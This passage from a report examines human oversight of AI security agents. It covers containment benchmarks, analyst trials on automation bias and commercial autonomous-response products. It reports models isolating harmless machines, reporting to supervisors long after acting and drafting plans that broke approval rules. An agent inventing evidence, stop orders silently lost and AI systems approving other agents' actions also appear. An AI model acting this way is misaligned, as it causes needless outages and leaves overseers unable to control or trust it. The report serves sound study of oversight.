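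This changes whether the agent should wait for approval. With the earlier figures for a laptop and a perfect reviewer, acting first is better only if the chance that the alert is genuine exceeds 62.5%. After a positive verdict, that chance is 84% with SIR-Bench's mix of cases and 3.5% in the example. The agent should therefore act first with SIR-Bench's mix and ask first in the example. But asking first there would send the analysts about 2,740 requests, of which 97 would be worth approving.

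The example illustrates the arithmetic and is not a forecast for a real company. SIR-Bench's false alarms are deliberately hard to recognize, and an agent would probably reject a larger share of ordinary ones. Simpler filters usually remove many alerts before an agent investigates, which raises the share of genuine alerts among those that remain. Several alerts may also concern the same machine, so 2,640 wrong verdicts could lead an agent to isolate far fewer computers. A sensible company would also not let an agent act on every positive verdict.

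### Agents with permission to contain

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested whether language models hold back when they have the power to act. In simulated incidents of up to 15 steps, a model could search logs, isolate machines, block internet domains and reset accounts while the attacker kept advancing. Four models each handled 40 incidents.

| Model | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with a wrong containment | Average step of first containment | Average step of final report |
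|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 | 13.5 |

The second column of percentages shows the share of incidents with at least one wrong containment, so GPT-5.2's 82.5% is not the share of its actions that were wrong. When the models acted, they identified the real threat but often contained harmless things as well. Each model checked trusted evidence about the target before only 38–54% of its containments.

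On average, GPT-5.2 reported eight steps after its first containment. A supervisor relying on the report would have learned of the action after more than half of the incident had passed. The scoring did little to discourage hasty containment, since GPT-5.2 scored higher overall than Claude Sonnet 4.5 despite making more mistakes.

Developers have since replaced all four models, so the rates may be out of date. In July 2026, *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models, including newer ones. It gave them copies of the disks of ten compromised cloud servers and asked for reports and a repair plan. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 72.4%, and no model identified every problem and planned all the repairs for any server. The models tended to propose the obvious first repair and leave out the rest. For example, an agent might remove a malicious program but miss the scheduled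 task that reinstalls it, and an analyst who trusted its report would reconnect the server too early.

Models also write plans that ignore the rules on approval. In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) had models from two providers draft response plans for 200 real incidents from a financial-sector security operations centre. A separate checking program removed 466 actions that needed approval and broke the centre's rules. This is another reason to enforce an agent's limits with separate software. *SOCpilot* and *SecRespond* tested only plans, so neither shows what would have happened if an agent had carried them out.

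### How fast people can stop the agent

None of these tests measured how long a command unit takes to understand what an agent is doing, or to stop it. *PocketAgents* timed its agents only from receiving a prompt to sending an action. *ARENA* deliberately leaves out the human analyst. Nyberg and colleagues included people as replacements for the agents, not as their supervisors.

The study by Rice and colleagues comes closest to testing human command. They added a supervisor to two trained agents in the fourth CAGE challenge, but the supervisor was a script that could see which machines the attacker really controlled. When it found such a machine, it ordered the responsible agent to restore it. Only 60.5% of its orders to one team of agents took effect, and 35.8% of its orders to the other. Nearly all the rest failed because the simulator discards any order that reaches an agent while it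 is busy. The supervisor gets no error message, and the log shows the agent as idle.

When the script waited until each agent was free, about 99% of its orders took effect. Against an attacker that concentrated on doing damage, this improved the first team's score by 173 points per episode, compared with a loss of about 1,116 points with no supervisor. Discarding orders sent to busy agents is a rule of this simulator, not a known fault in any product, but a real command unit would face the same danger if an agent could miss a stop order without anyone noticing. A stop order should interrupt whatever the agent is doing, and the agent should confirm that it has stopped.

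A test with real supervisors would not be hard to design. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) proposes comparing the shortest time in which an agent has caused harm with the time it takes to alert an analyst and stop the agent under a realistic workload. Suppose an agent can take down a server 20 seconds after its verdict. If the alert takes 5 seconds to arrive, the analyst needs 60 seconds to decide and the stop command takes 10 seconds, the whole process takes 75 seconds, which is too slow to prevent the outage. Researchers could measure these times on a network like the Swedish one by having the agent deliberately make some wrong decisions while analysts handle their usual alerts.

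## Experiments on how well people review an agent's verdicts

Tests on practice networks mostly leave out the human supervisor. Experiments on reviewers have people judge an agent's verdicts, but in most of them no action follows, such as taking a computer offline. These experiments can still help a company set limits for an agent, because an analyst who does not recognise a wrong verdict will not stop the resulting action.

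### Microsoft's trial with 167 analysts

Most of the suspicious emails that employees report to their company's security team are harmless. Of 93 randomly chosen emails that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 were attacks. Microsoft's agent for sorting such reports closes the ones it judges harmless, so analysts see only the rest. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested the agent with 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft, randomly assigned to three groups.

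| Group | Analysts | Order of the emails | Agent's verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | Hidden |
| Blind | 59 | Emails the agent judged malicious came first | Hidden |
| Aware | 56 | Same as the Blind group | Shown |

Each analyst judged 25 emails and could not change an answer later. They had access to screenshots, links and safe copies of the attachments. Their pay depended on speed and accuracy, and recognising an attack earned four times as many points as recognising a harmless email.

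The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono had to plant errors. Each analyst received one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict and one attack with a false "harmless" verdict. For the attack, Bono reused the agent's explanation of a similar harmless email. The other 23 emails, four of them attacks, kept their correct verdicts. Bono told the Aware group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "harmless" verdicts were right, which was accurate for the emails they were about to see.

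With the agent, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute. This figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, that 12% of the emails are attacks, and that analysts read only the emails the agent flags. If 20% of the emails are attacks, the agent misses a fifth of them, and a fifth of its "malicious" verdicts are wrong, the figure falls to about 3.1 times. In both cases, Bono attributes 83% of the gain to skipping the emails the agent judged harmless and 17% to seeing its verdicts and explanations.

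The Aware group judged all 25 emails, so Bono could also measure their accuracy on the ones they would normally skip. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Aware group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Malicious (right) | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless | Harmless (right) | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 54% | 48% |
| Attack | Harmless (planted error) | 46% | 17% |

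The last row is the most worrying. Analysts who saw the agent call an attack harmless were nearly three times as likely to miss it as analysts who had only the email. Each analyst saw only one of these planted errors, so the 46% miss rate represents about 26 of 56 analysts, and the true rate could plausibly be from 33% to 59%. The difference from the control group is still unlikely to be due to chance.

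The planted errors may not resemble real ones. They were attacks that the agent had recognised, but an attack that really fools an agent may be better disguised, so even unaided analysts might miss more than 17% of such attacks. The borrowed explanations were also generic, and an agent that had misread a particular email might describe it more convincingly. Bono works for Microsoft, which has an interest in showing that the agent helps, although the paper does include the least flattering result.

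### Did the analysts rubber-stamp?

Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts, because the Aware group accepted the planted false positives (54%) about as often as the control group made the same mistake unaided (48%). The Aware group also spent about 50% longer on attacks, which suggests that they investigated them. But each analyst saw only one planted false positive, so the data are consistent with anything from 13 percentage points fewer errors in the Aware group than in the control group to 25 points more. The trial therefore cannot rule out substantial rubber-stamping.

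The 54% matters for an agent that acts to contain attacks, even if the agent did not cause it. If the agent had acted whenever an analyst agreed with it, the analysts would have stopped only 46% of the wrong actions and blocked 12% of the right ones. The 46% is close to the figure for the weaker reviewer in the earlier rule for weighing delay against error. These are the trial's closest figures for approval before action, but they come from only five different false positives, all emails that looked suspicious to about half of the people who had no agent. An analyst deciding whether to shut down a server may be more careful, or may know less about the server than most people know about email.

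### Whether anyone should review "harmless" verdicts

When analysts reviewed emails the agent had judged non-malicious, they caught about 54% of the planted misses. Without review, they would have caught none. Bono sees "little benefit to exposing analysts to emails the agent judges non-malicious" because analysts are likely to agree with the agent anyway, but this overstates how often they agreed. An unreviewed miss is also easy to overlook later, because the agent takes no action to report.

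The case for skipping these emails depends on how much time it saves. The Aware group took about 1.8 minutes to review each one. (The paper gives the times in seconds, but they are probably minutes, since reviewing 25 emails in 50 seconds is implausible.) Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 118 of them attacks. The agent misses a fifth of the attacks, about 24, and calls 882 emails harmless. The following estimates apply the trial's times and error rates to those 882 emails.

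| How analysts treat the 882 "harmless" verdicts | Hours | Missed attacks caught | Harmless emails wrongly called attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Review with the verdict shown | 27 | 13 | 120 |
| Review with the verdict hidden | 35 | 20 | 300 |

Full review with the verdict shown takes about two hours for each attack it catches. If an analyst costs $60 an hour, that is about $130 per attack, or $320 if each of the 120 false alarms takes another 20 minutes to clear. This could be cheap compared with the cost of a stolen password. However, an employee who reports an email is already suspicious of it and probably did not click, so many of the caught attacks would not have harmed that person. The danger is that less suspicious colleagues received the same email.

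Bono also argues that skipping the emails does not reduce protection. With an agent that misses a fifth of attacks, the analysts and agent together caught 70% of attacks, against 79% for the control group. The difference was not statistically significant, and it shrank to four points after adjusting for experience. But it could still be real, and four points is outside the three-point band that the paper gives as an example of an acceptable change. Based on the trial's figures, reviewing every email would raise the 70% to about 81%.

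A small team that cannot spare 27 hours is probably right to skip most "harmless" verdicts, but it should not skip all of them. Checking a random tenth with the verdict hidden would take about three and a half hours and catch perhaps two attacks. More importantly, the team could then estimate how many attacks the agent misses and decide whether wider review is worthwhile. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports that a better design cut the share of attacks an agent missed on one benchmark from 40.4% to 3.1%. At 3.1%, the 1,000 emails would contain about four missed attacks, and reviewers would spend roughly 27 hours to find two.

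A company can also let fixed rules decide which "harmless" verdicts to trust. Canale (2026) tested this in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, using a simulated network modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Without such rules, a language model removed 90% of the false alarms it saw from the analysts' queue, but also 31–44% of the attacks. Canale then sent every high-risk alert straight to analysts and let the model close others only when it was at least 90% confident. The model wrongly closed none of the 25 attacks left to it. On fresh data, four attacks slipped through. The rules worked mainly by taking the decision away from the model, since 80% of the detected attacks went to analysts whatever its verdict.

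### West Point cadets and the public

People differ in how readily they follow wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

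The predicted rate of following the AI's advice when it was wrong was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for sex, age, skill at the task and attitudes to AI. The paper's unadjusted figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower mainly because they give errors as a share of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference. The comparison cannot establish this, because people were not randomly assigned to West Point. Cadets were also much better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The adjustment for skill should account for some of this effect. The public also took the test in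 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were far more common.

One result suggests that the cadets had better judgement than the public, as well as being more stubborn. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of trials) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). Members of the public changed theirs about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). A command unit that publishes an agent's error rates may therefore get little benefit unless its analysts also learn how to use them.

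Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. Judging by the number of trials, this figure seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change, so it probably exaggerates their distrust. Rejecting correct advice can still be disastrous. In an example Kahn and colleagues cite, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification.

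The experiment tested only whether people follow wrong advice (an error of commission), not whether they overlook a threat because the system did not flag it (an error of omission). The cadets' good result therefore does not show that soldiers would catch the attacks an agent misses. Microsoft's analysts did worst when the agent called an attack harmless, which is close to an error of omission.

### What experience and stakes seem to change

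*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) tries to explain why experiments on automation bias disagree. It counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not, though the count is approximate because one study appears twice among the nine.

Five of the studies that found automation bias used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small sums for short tasks, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers earn more by finishing quickly and have no stake in the answer. All four studies that found no automation bias tested specialists on tasks from their own jobs. When specialists did show the bias on such tasks, the evidence for it was much weaker. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that a lack of incentive to check may have caused much of the bias in earlier studies.

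This explanation is plausible, but the Microsoft trial suggests it is incomplete. The participants were professional analysts doing a normal part of their job, with extra pay for accuracy, and a wrong "harmless" verdict still raised their miss rate by 29 points. Perhaps pay for speed made them behave a little like the Mechanical Turk workers, but the result would still be relevant because real security operations centres also press analysts to clear the queue.

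Early work on automation bias came from aviation, medicine and the armed forces. As *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) recounts, Parasuraman and Manzey brought much of it together in 2010 and attributed over-reliance to how people divide their attention. On this account, an analyst with forty open alerts looks less closely at those the agent seems to have settled. Even a conscientious expert will sometimes miss errors, and a warning to "stay vigilant" will not help much if the workload stays the same.

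A more accurate agent can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. If a company halves its agent's error rate, reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, and that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

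### Explanations and confidence displays

An explanation may help an analyst reject a bad verdict, or it may make the verdict more persuasive. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises experiments showing that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. For example, an analyst can easily check "This laptop contacted a known malware server at 02:14" in the network log. But to check one of the Microsoft agent's sample explanations, that an email's content "aligns with legitimate marketing practices", an analyst has to judge the email again.

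*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four ways of displaying an AI's reasoning. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each display.

| Display | Correct judgements | Seconds per alert |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 |
| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 |
| "What if" panel (what would change the verdict) | 78% | 21.2 |
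| Confidence bar with optional reasons | 82% | 19.1 |

People were fastest with short written reasons, but novices in particular tended to trust them too much. Of the people shown confidence bars, 42% said they glanced at the display but rarely inspected the details. The "what if" panel produced good results but required the most mental effort.

Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, does not report results separately for alerts on which the AI was wrong, so the best display may have helped people catch the AI's errors or may have led them to accept good advice more often. The experiment also had no condition without an explanation. The results support giving analysts reasons they can open and test rather than a bare confidence bar, but they do not show that any of these displays reduces automation bias.

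A confidence score is easy to misread when a missed attack costs more than a false alarm. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use a standard rule for the probability at which an alert deserves investigation:

t = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold t is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. An analyst should then investigate an alert with a 20% chance of being genuine, although "20% confidence" may look like a reason to close it. In Chowdhury and Tanvir's simulation, displays that ignored costs led to more missed attacks. But they tested no people and assumed that analysts who see a raw score investigate only when it is above 70%. The result follows largely from that assumption.

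*Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) reports that people in simulated alert triage accepted assertive recommendations more readily than hedged ones, even if they had been sceptical before. Participants tended to settle into trust or distrust early, and some who had encountered an early error kept overriding the AI after its advice improved. Malamas and Koutras attribute this to the early error, but everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to notice the error.

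Explanations also take time to read. In *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations*, a researcher at the University at Buffalo School of Management found from 32 interviews with security professionals that AI tools reduced the number of alerts but left people to interpret explanations, confidence scores and evidence trails.

A more promising method is to have the analyst decide before seeing the agent's verdict. *Trusting the Tool* cites experiments in which this reduced over-reliance. The Microsoft control group, who saw no verdict, give a rough idea of how it might work in security. They caught 83% of the attacks in the planted-error test but wrongly flagged 35% of ordinary harmless emails. Showing analysts the verdict afterwards, and asking them to look again only where they disagree with it, might keep most of the benefit with fewer false alarms. This would still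 take too long for every alert, so a company could reserve it for irreversible actions and a random sample of the rest.

### Time pressure

Veto windows and urgent requests give reviewers little time. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the share was above or below 25%. Good advice led them to correct a mistake in only 29 assessments.

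Time pressure left the 7% roughly unchanged, but the estimates were further from the truth. If security analysts behave in the same way, a sixty-second veto window would not make them follow bad advice more often, but they might make larger mistakes when they did, such as approving the isolation of a whole department when isolating one laptop would have been enough. This is a guess based on results from another profession, which came from small numbers and were not tested for statistical significance.

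### Supervising an agent that acts

Security experiments that come closer to supervision often leave out its essential part, in which a person must notice the agent's error and overrule it. *Bounded Reasoning* (2026), a paper on human and AI cyber defence, cites a 2025 experiment on teams of people and agents, but teammates share the work rather than supervise it. In *Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game* (2024), people and an agent played the same defence game separately, and the agent made decisions similar to theirs.

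Vendors tend to measure speed and average accuracy. Dropzone, which sells AI agents for security teams, tested 148 security professionals and found that they worked faster and more accurately with AI, according to Help Net Security's *Your SOC is tired, AI isn't*. These averages can improve even if people get worse at catching the agent's mistakes, as the Microsoft trial shows. A small field study at a university is more encouraging, because analysts overrode the agent in all seven cases of outright disagreement.

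None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether people lose the skills that supervision requires. The Microsoft trial, for example, took each analyst about an hour. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised this concern in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), where she argued that automation takes over the routine work through which operators keep their skills, but operators are still expected to step in when something unusual happens. The pilots of Air France flight 447 later faced this situation. A junior analyst who never sees the emails an agent closes may likewise have little chance to learn what a harmless email looks like. A company could test for this effect by giving analysts a set of cases without the agent every few months and comparing their scores over time.

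### Before the action and after it

Analysts in the Microsoft trial recognised a little under half of the wrong "malicious" verdicts, which is a rough measure of what a reviewer adds before the agent acts. None of these experiments measured what a reviewer adds after the agent has isolated a computer, when the analyst must decide whether to release it. In a related study by Parakh and Feigh (2026), people played a game with several AI agents and delayed outcomes, and they adjusted their decisions differently after gains than after losses. Supervisors who judge an agent by its latest results may therefore change its limits for poor reasons.

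An example shows why the missing measurement matters. Suppose a wrongly isolated laptop stays offline for eight hours unless a reviewer recognises the mistake. If the reviewer checks before the agent acts and recognises 46% of such mistakes, the average outage is 0.54 × 8 ≈ 4.3 hours. If the same reviewer checks an hour after the isolation, the average is 0.46 × 1 + 0.54 × 8 ≈ 4.8 hours, about half an hour longer. Raising recognition to 80% with the later review would cut the average to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 hours. For a reversible action like this one, better recognition would therefore help more than earlier review.

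The illustration assumes that people recognise a mistake equally well before and after the agent acts. They might do better afterwards, because the laptop's owner has called to complain and there is more evidence to examine. They might also do worse, because an isolated computer looks compromised and releasing one that an attacker really controls would be the analyst's own mistake. Researchers could test this by giving analysts the same wrong verdicts and randomly choosing whether the agent asks first or acts first.

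## What deployed systems and surveys of defenders show

Reports from working systems are better evidence of what organisations let an agent do, and of what analysts do with its output, than of how accurate the agent is. They are weak evidence about accuracy because on a live network, unlike in an experiment, nobody knows for certain which of the agent's verdicts are wrong.

### Automatic blocking in four US states

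In 2020, Arizona, Louisiana, Massachusetts, Texas and Arizona's Maricopa County tested software that could block suspected attackers without human approval. Warnings about attackers came through the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which shares news of attacks among state and local governments. Johns Hopkins APL, which developed the benefit-and-regret matrix, led the one-year trial, and CISA paid for it. According to APL's *New Cyber Defense Feed Protects Government Systems in Live Trial*, the software blocked traffic to and from suspicious internet addresses, web domains and files.

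StateScoop's *Automated cyberthreat intelligence pilot reduced states’ response times to minutes* gives the time from detecting a threat to blocking it under three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Time to block |
|---|---|
| Staff do everything by hand | Often as long as three days |
| Software does the work, but a person approves the block | About eight hours |
| Software does everything | About three minutes |

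The trial became known for the drop from three days to three minutes, but the eight-hour figure is more informative. Automating everything except the approval already saved about 64 of the 72 hours. Most of the old delay therefore came from collecting, scoring and typing in the warnings, and an agency could remove it without giving up approval. (The starting point is a little uncertain, because CISA's *Enabling Rapid Cyber Response* gives three days as the average.)

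The last eight hours can still matter, because attackers soon abandon the addresses they use. One state blocked nearly 500,000 attacks from sources on the list, 56% of them on the day MS-ISAC's partners first detected the source. Waiting for approval would have let some of those through. How much harm they would have done is unclear, because the laboratory's announcement does not define an attack. If every blocked connection counts as one, a single automated scanner could account for thousands.

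The blocks counted as low-regret because the software checked how much harm a mistaken block would do, as well as how suspicious the source looked. Frick's *Applying “Low-Regret” Methodology for Cyber Threat Intelligence Triage* (2021) explains that the software first sets aside anything that many organisations depend on, such as search engines. It then looks for signs that the source is unlikely to be essential to anyone, such as a newly registered web domain. Analysts examine whatever fails these checks. Frick, who led the trial, argues that attackers have often stopped using an address by the time it is proven malicious. A colleague described the principle to him as "it's OK to be wrong as long as you're not sorry," according to Route Fifty's *States testing automated, shared threat intelligence cut response time to minutes* (2020).

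The laboratory's announcement, CISA's fact sheet and Frick's papers don't report how many of the states' blocks were wrong. They cite "near certainty" that a block will not disrupt operations, but this is the standard for adding a source to the list, not a measurement of what happened afterwards. Frick reports that analysts used their time better by reviewing the automated blocks and fixing any problems than by checking each warning first. This is useful evidence for reviewing actions after they are taken, but only for blocking sources that hardly anyone uses.

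MS-ISAC later offered automated warnings much more widely. The Center for Internet Security's *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* reports that subscribers to MS-ISAC's redesigned feeds grew from a few hundred to over 7,500, and that analysts spent 2024 cleaning up its data to reduce false positives.

### A university agent that could only read

The agent in a 14-month university study had much less authority. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how two doctoral students worked as junior analysts in a large university's security operations centre and built an agent to do the repetitive part of the job. Given an alert, the agent looks up the outside address, searches the logs for the university computer that contacted it, identifies the computer's owner and drafts a report. All its tools are read-only, so an error wastes an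 investigation but cannot disconnect anyone.

In the last four months, six of the more experienced analysts used the agent on 108 alerts they chose. The analysts decided each case and signed the final report.

| What the analyst kept from the agent's draft | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Some or all of the text | 98 | 91% |
| The recommended action, or advice to do nothing | 74 | 69% |
| The verdict | 72 | 67% |

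The 91% figure overstates how much analysts trusted the agent. They often kept its account of the evidence but deleted its advice. In 34 cases they removed the action it proposed and recommended none, and they never added a stronger one. The agent proposed nothing for the 38 alerts it called benign, so it proposed an action for at most 70, and the analysts rejected about half of those. In two cases they did so only because somebody had already acted. Even so, an agent allowed to act on its own advice would have taken many actions that the analysts considered unnecessary.

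The agent and the analyst disagreed outright on seven alerts, all of which the agent called malicious and the analyst called benign. The agent was clearly wrong in only one case. A Windows computer had contacted a harmless website that tells visitors their internet address. Some password-stealing malware uses such sites, so the alert linked to a page about one such program. The agent reported that malware as though it were on the computer, despite finding no sign of it there.

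The other six were matters of judgement. In five, the agent and the analysts disagreed about how much a clean reputation should count in favour of an address whose traffic matches a known attack. In four of these, the firewall had already dropped the traffic, which came from large cloud providers such as Amazon and Google. The analysts closed the cases as benign because nothing had got through, so the disagreement was partly about what "benign" means. The seven cases show that analysts were willing to overrule the agent, but nobody outside the centre checked whether the analysts were right.

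The agent also lacked local knowledge. It called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of those 26 involved the same pattern, a kind of tunnel that lets people reach a computer from outside. Such a tunnel might be alarming on a bank's network, but university students set them up routinely. The analysts knew this, and the agent had no tool for finding it out. A written rule would fix this particular gap.

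The paper's counts imply that analysts accepted all 38 of the agent's benign verdicts, which is the most worrying result. All 38 may have been right, but the analysts' agreement is not much reassurance, because in Microsoft's trial analysts missed 46% of the attacks that the agent had called harmless. Even if an independent expert had confirmed all 38, the agent's benign verdicts could still be wrong as much as 8% of the time.

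### Why screenshots changed the analysts' minds

At first the analysts hardly used the agent. It reported its search results as text, which they did not trust even though it was correct. One analyst repeated every search by hand, which took away any reason to use the agent.

The researchers then changed the agent's software to capture a screenshot of each page it consulted. Analysts had used the agent on only three alerts in the four weeks before this change. They used it on 105 in the following two months and kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of those. In the last four weeks measured, the agent handled 48% of the centre's alerts.

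The reason was that the language model could invent a sentence about a search result but could not produce images, so a screenshot had to come from the real page. An analyst could confirm the result at a glance without repeating the search. Banstola and colleagues conclude that adoption depends on how easily people can verify the output as well as how accurate it is. The researchers also changed other things, including the layout of the reports, and three alerts are too few for a proper comparison. But the conclusion fits the earlier experiments in which explanations helped only when checking was easy.

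A screenshot proves that a search returned a certain result, but not that the result matters. The agent looked up the password-stealing malware in a public database, and a screenshot of that page would have been genuine but misleading.

Screenshots did not reveal every error either. In one report, the agent invented a web address that resembled the pattern in the alert, and the analyst found out only by asking where the address had come from. Analysts sent no follow-up message in 91 of the 108 cases, so some of those reports could contain similar inventions that went unnoticed.

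Analysts also removed the agent's expressions of doubt from 26 reports. They often had good reasons, such as knowing about the tunnels. But a manager who reads only the finished report can't tell that the agent was unsure. An investigator would need the original draft to find out, so the centre should keep both the draft and the finished report.

The three most frequent users estimated that the agent saved them 30–50% of their time, but there are no timings of the same analysts working without it. One of them took longer with the agent than the eight minutes they had estimated for a routine case by hand. Another said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." This suggests that the analyst finds the agent useful, but it again raises the concern that analysts will lose skills, especially in a centre with many student analysts.

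### Who decides in current products

Some commercial products can act without human approval. Microsoft's automatic attack disruption, for example, can cut a computer off from others or disable a user's account while an attack is in progress. Darktrace, a British security company, lets customers choose whether its product acts on its own or waits for approval. The table summarises the two companies' own descriptions.

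| | Microsoft attack disruption | Darktrace |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without approval | Contains or isolates devices, disables accounts, restricts what a suspect account can reach | Any permitted response in autonomous mode, from blocking a connection to quarantining a device |
| Waits for approval | Nothing, though some other Defender repairs do | Every response in Human Confirmation mode |
| What staff see | A tag and yellow banner on the incident, and the status of each affected device or account | Recommended, pending and active responses |
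| How staff can limit it | Exclude particular accounts, addresses or groups of devices | Limit it to certain times, devices or events |

Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains that staff can release a device or account afterwards. Isolation also has a time limit. But security teams have no say in whether the first action happens. The "complete control" Microsoft promises them covers investigation and recovery.

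Microsoft lets customers set the automation level for a group of devices to "Full" or "Semi". Under "Semi", some repairs wait for a person's approval but attack disruption does not, though an administrator could easily assume from the name that every action does. To exclude a group of devices from attack disruption, the administrator has to choose "no automated response", which Microsoft discourages for more than a few devices. That exclusion also affects other automated investigation and repair, so a company that only wants to require approval before its servers are isolated may have to give up more automation than it intended.

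The customer's other software can also undo an action by accident. Some companies run a program that regularly checks that every current employee has a working account. Microsoft warns that such a program could switch an account back on while an attacker still controls it.

Microsoft claims "a confidence level of 99% or higher" for containment, based on data from customers' networks. It defines this as precision, the share of detections that are correct, so the figure already accounts for how rare real attacks are. If the claim is true, the agent performs far better than the simulated agents in earlier sections. But Microsoft sells the product, and it decides which detections were correct by combining its own models' output with its experts' judgement. The page doesn't state how many actions the agent took or how many were mistakes. Even at 99% precision, 1,000 of every 100,000 actions would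 be wrong.

A newer feature of Microsoft's software is even harder to assess. When the software detects signs that someone has stolen passwords from a computer, it can restrict the accounts that may be exposed before anyone misuses them. If nothing happens afterwards, the restriction may have prevented an attack or there may never have been one, and the analyst who reviews it has little evidence either way.

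Darktrace reports that many customers begin with Human Confirmation mode and switch to full autonomy within weeks. During that time, a company can compare the agent's recommendations with its analysts' decisions, but it may not face a serious attack.

Heinemeyer (2019) argues for autonomy in *Containing Cyber Threats with Autonomous Response* by describing a customer whose staff never approved anything. The software recommended blocking a suspicious download, then recommended stronger measures as the attack grew. After about five days, at least 40 devices were encrypting files. Heinemeyer, who worked for Darktrace, says autonomous mode would have stopped the attack at the download. It may well have, but somebody who looked at the requests once a day could probably have stopped it too, so the case is mainly an argument against asking for approval when nobody is there to answer. A second Darktrace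 case supports autonomy better because that attack succeeded in the early hours of the morning, when staff were probably asleep.

Approval may not always come from a person. Darktrace's *Introducing Darktrace MCP* (2026) announced a way for customers' AI assistants to connect to its products and use them. In one product, which monitors how employees use AI, an assistant with the right permissions can confirm, extend or clear a response. Darktrace advises customers to keep human oversight of disruptive actions and offers a read-only connection. If a customer ignores this advice, one AI system could approve another's actions while the customer's records show that every action was confirmed.

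Blackpoint Cyber, a smaller company, released an agent in July 2026 that contains threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts by itself when its confidence is high, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026). A customer should find out what the confidence threshold is, who set it, and whether a locked-out employee can reach somebody at night who can restore the account.

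### Which actions defenders would delegate

The 23 experts Lohn and colleagues interviewed for their 2023 study were cautious about this kind of authority. Most saw partial autonomy as a necessary step before full autonomy. The study suggests granting less autonomy as actions become more complex and mistakes more harmful, and gives temporarily stopping a service and permanently wiping a computer as examples of risky actions. Several interviewees favoured a scale of autonomy like the one for self-driving cars. They also wanted operators to be able to redirect or terminate an agent, and wanted logs that record its reasons.

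Lohn and colleagues add that human defenders rarely have full authority to act without approval. An agent allowed to disable any account can therefore have more authority than the junior analyst who reviews its work. A company could reasonably start by giving the agent no more authority than that analyst has.

Three more recent surveys asked about delegation. Campus Technology's *AI Attacks Push Organizations Toward Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2026) reports on one by the security company Kai. SecurityInfoWatch's *Arctic Wolf Report Highlights Growing Trust Gap as AI Adoption Accelerates* covers another, of 1,350 security and IT decision-makers. The third, Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026*, surveyed 1,540 people in late 2025 and covers autonomy in *Chapter 3*.

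| What respondents said | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| AI can act independently in our security operations centre | 14% | Darktrace |
| We allow automated repairs without human approval | 32% | Kai |
| We trust AI with narrow actions, such as blocking malicious addresses | 53% | Arctic Wolf |
| AI can act in our centre, but only with human approval | 70% | Darktrace |

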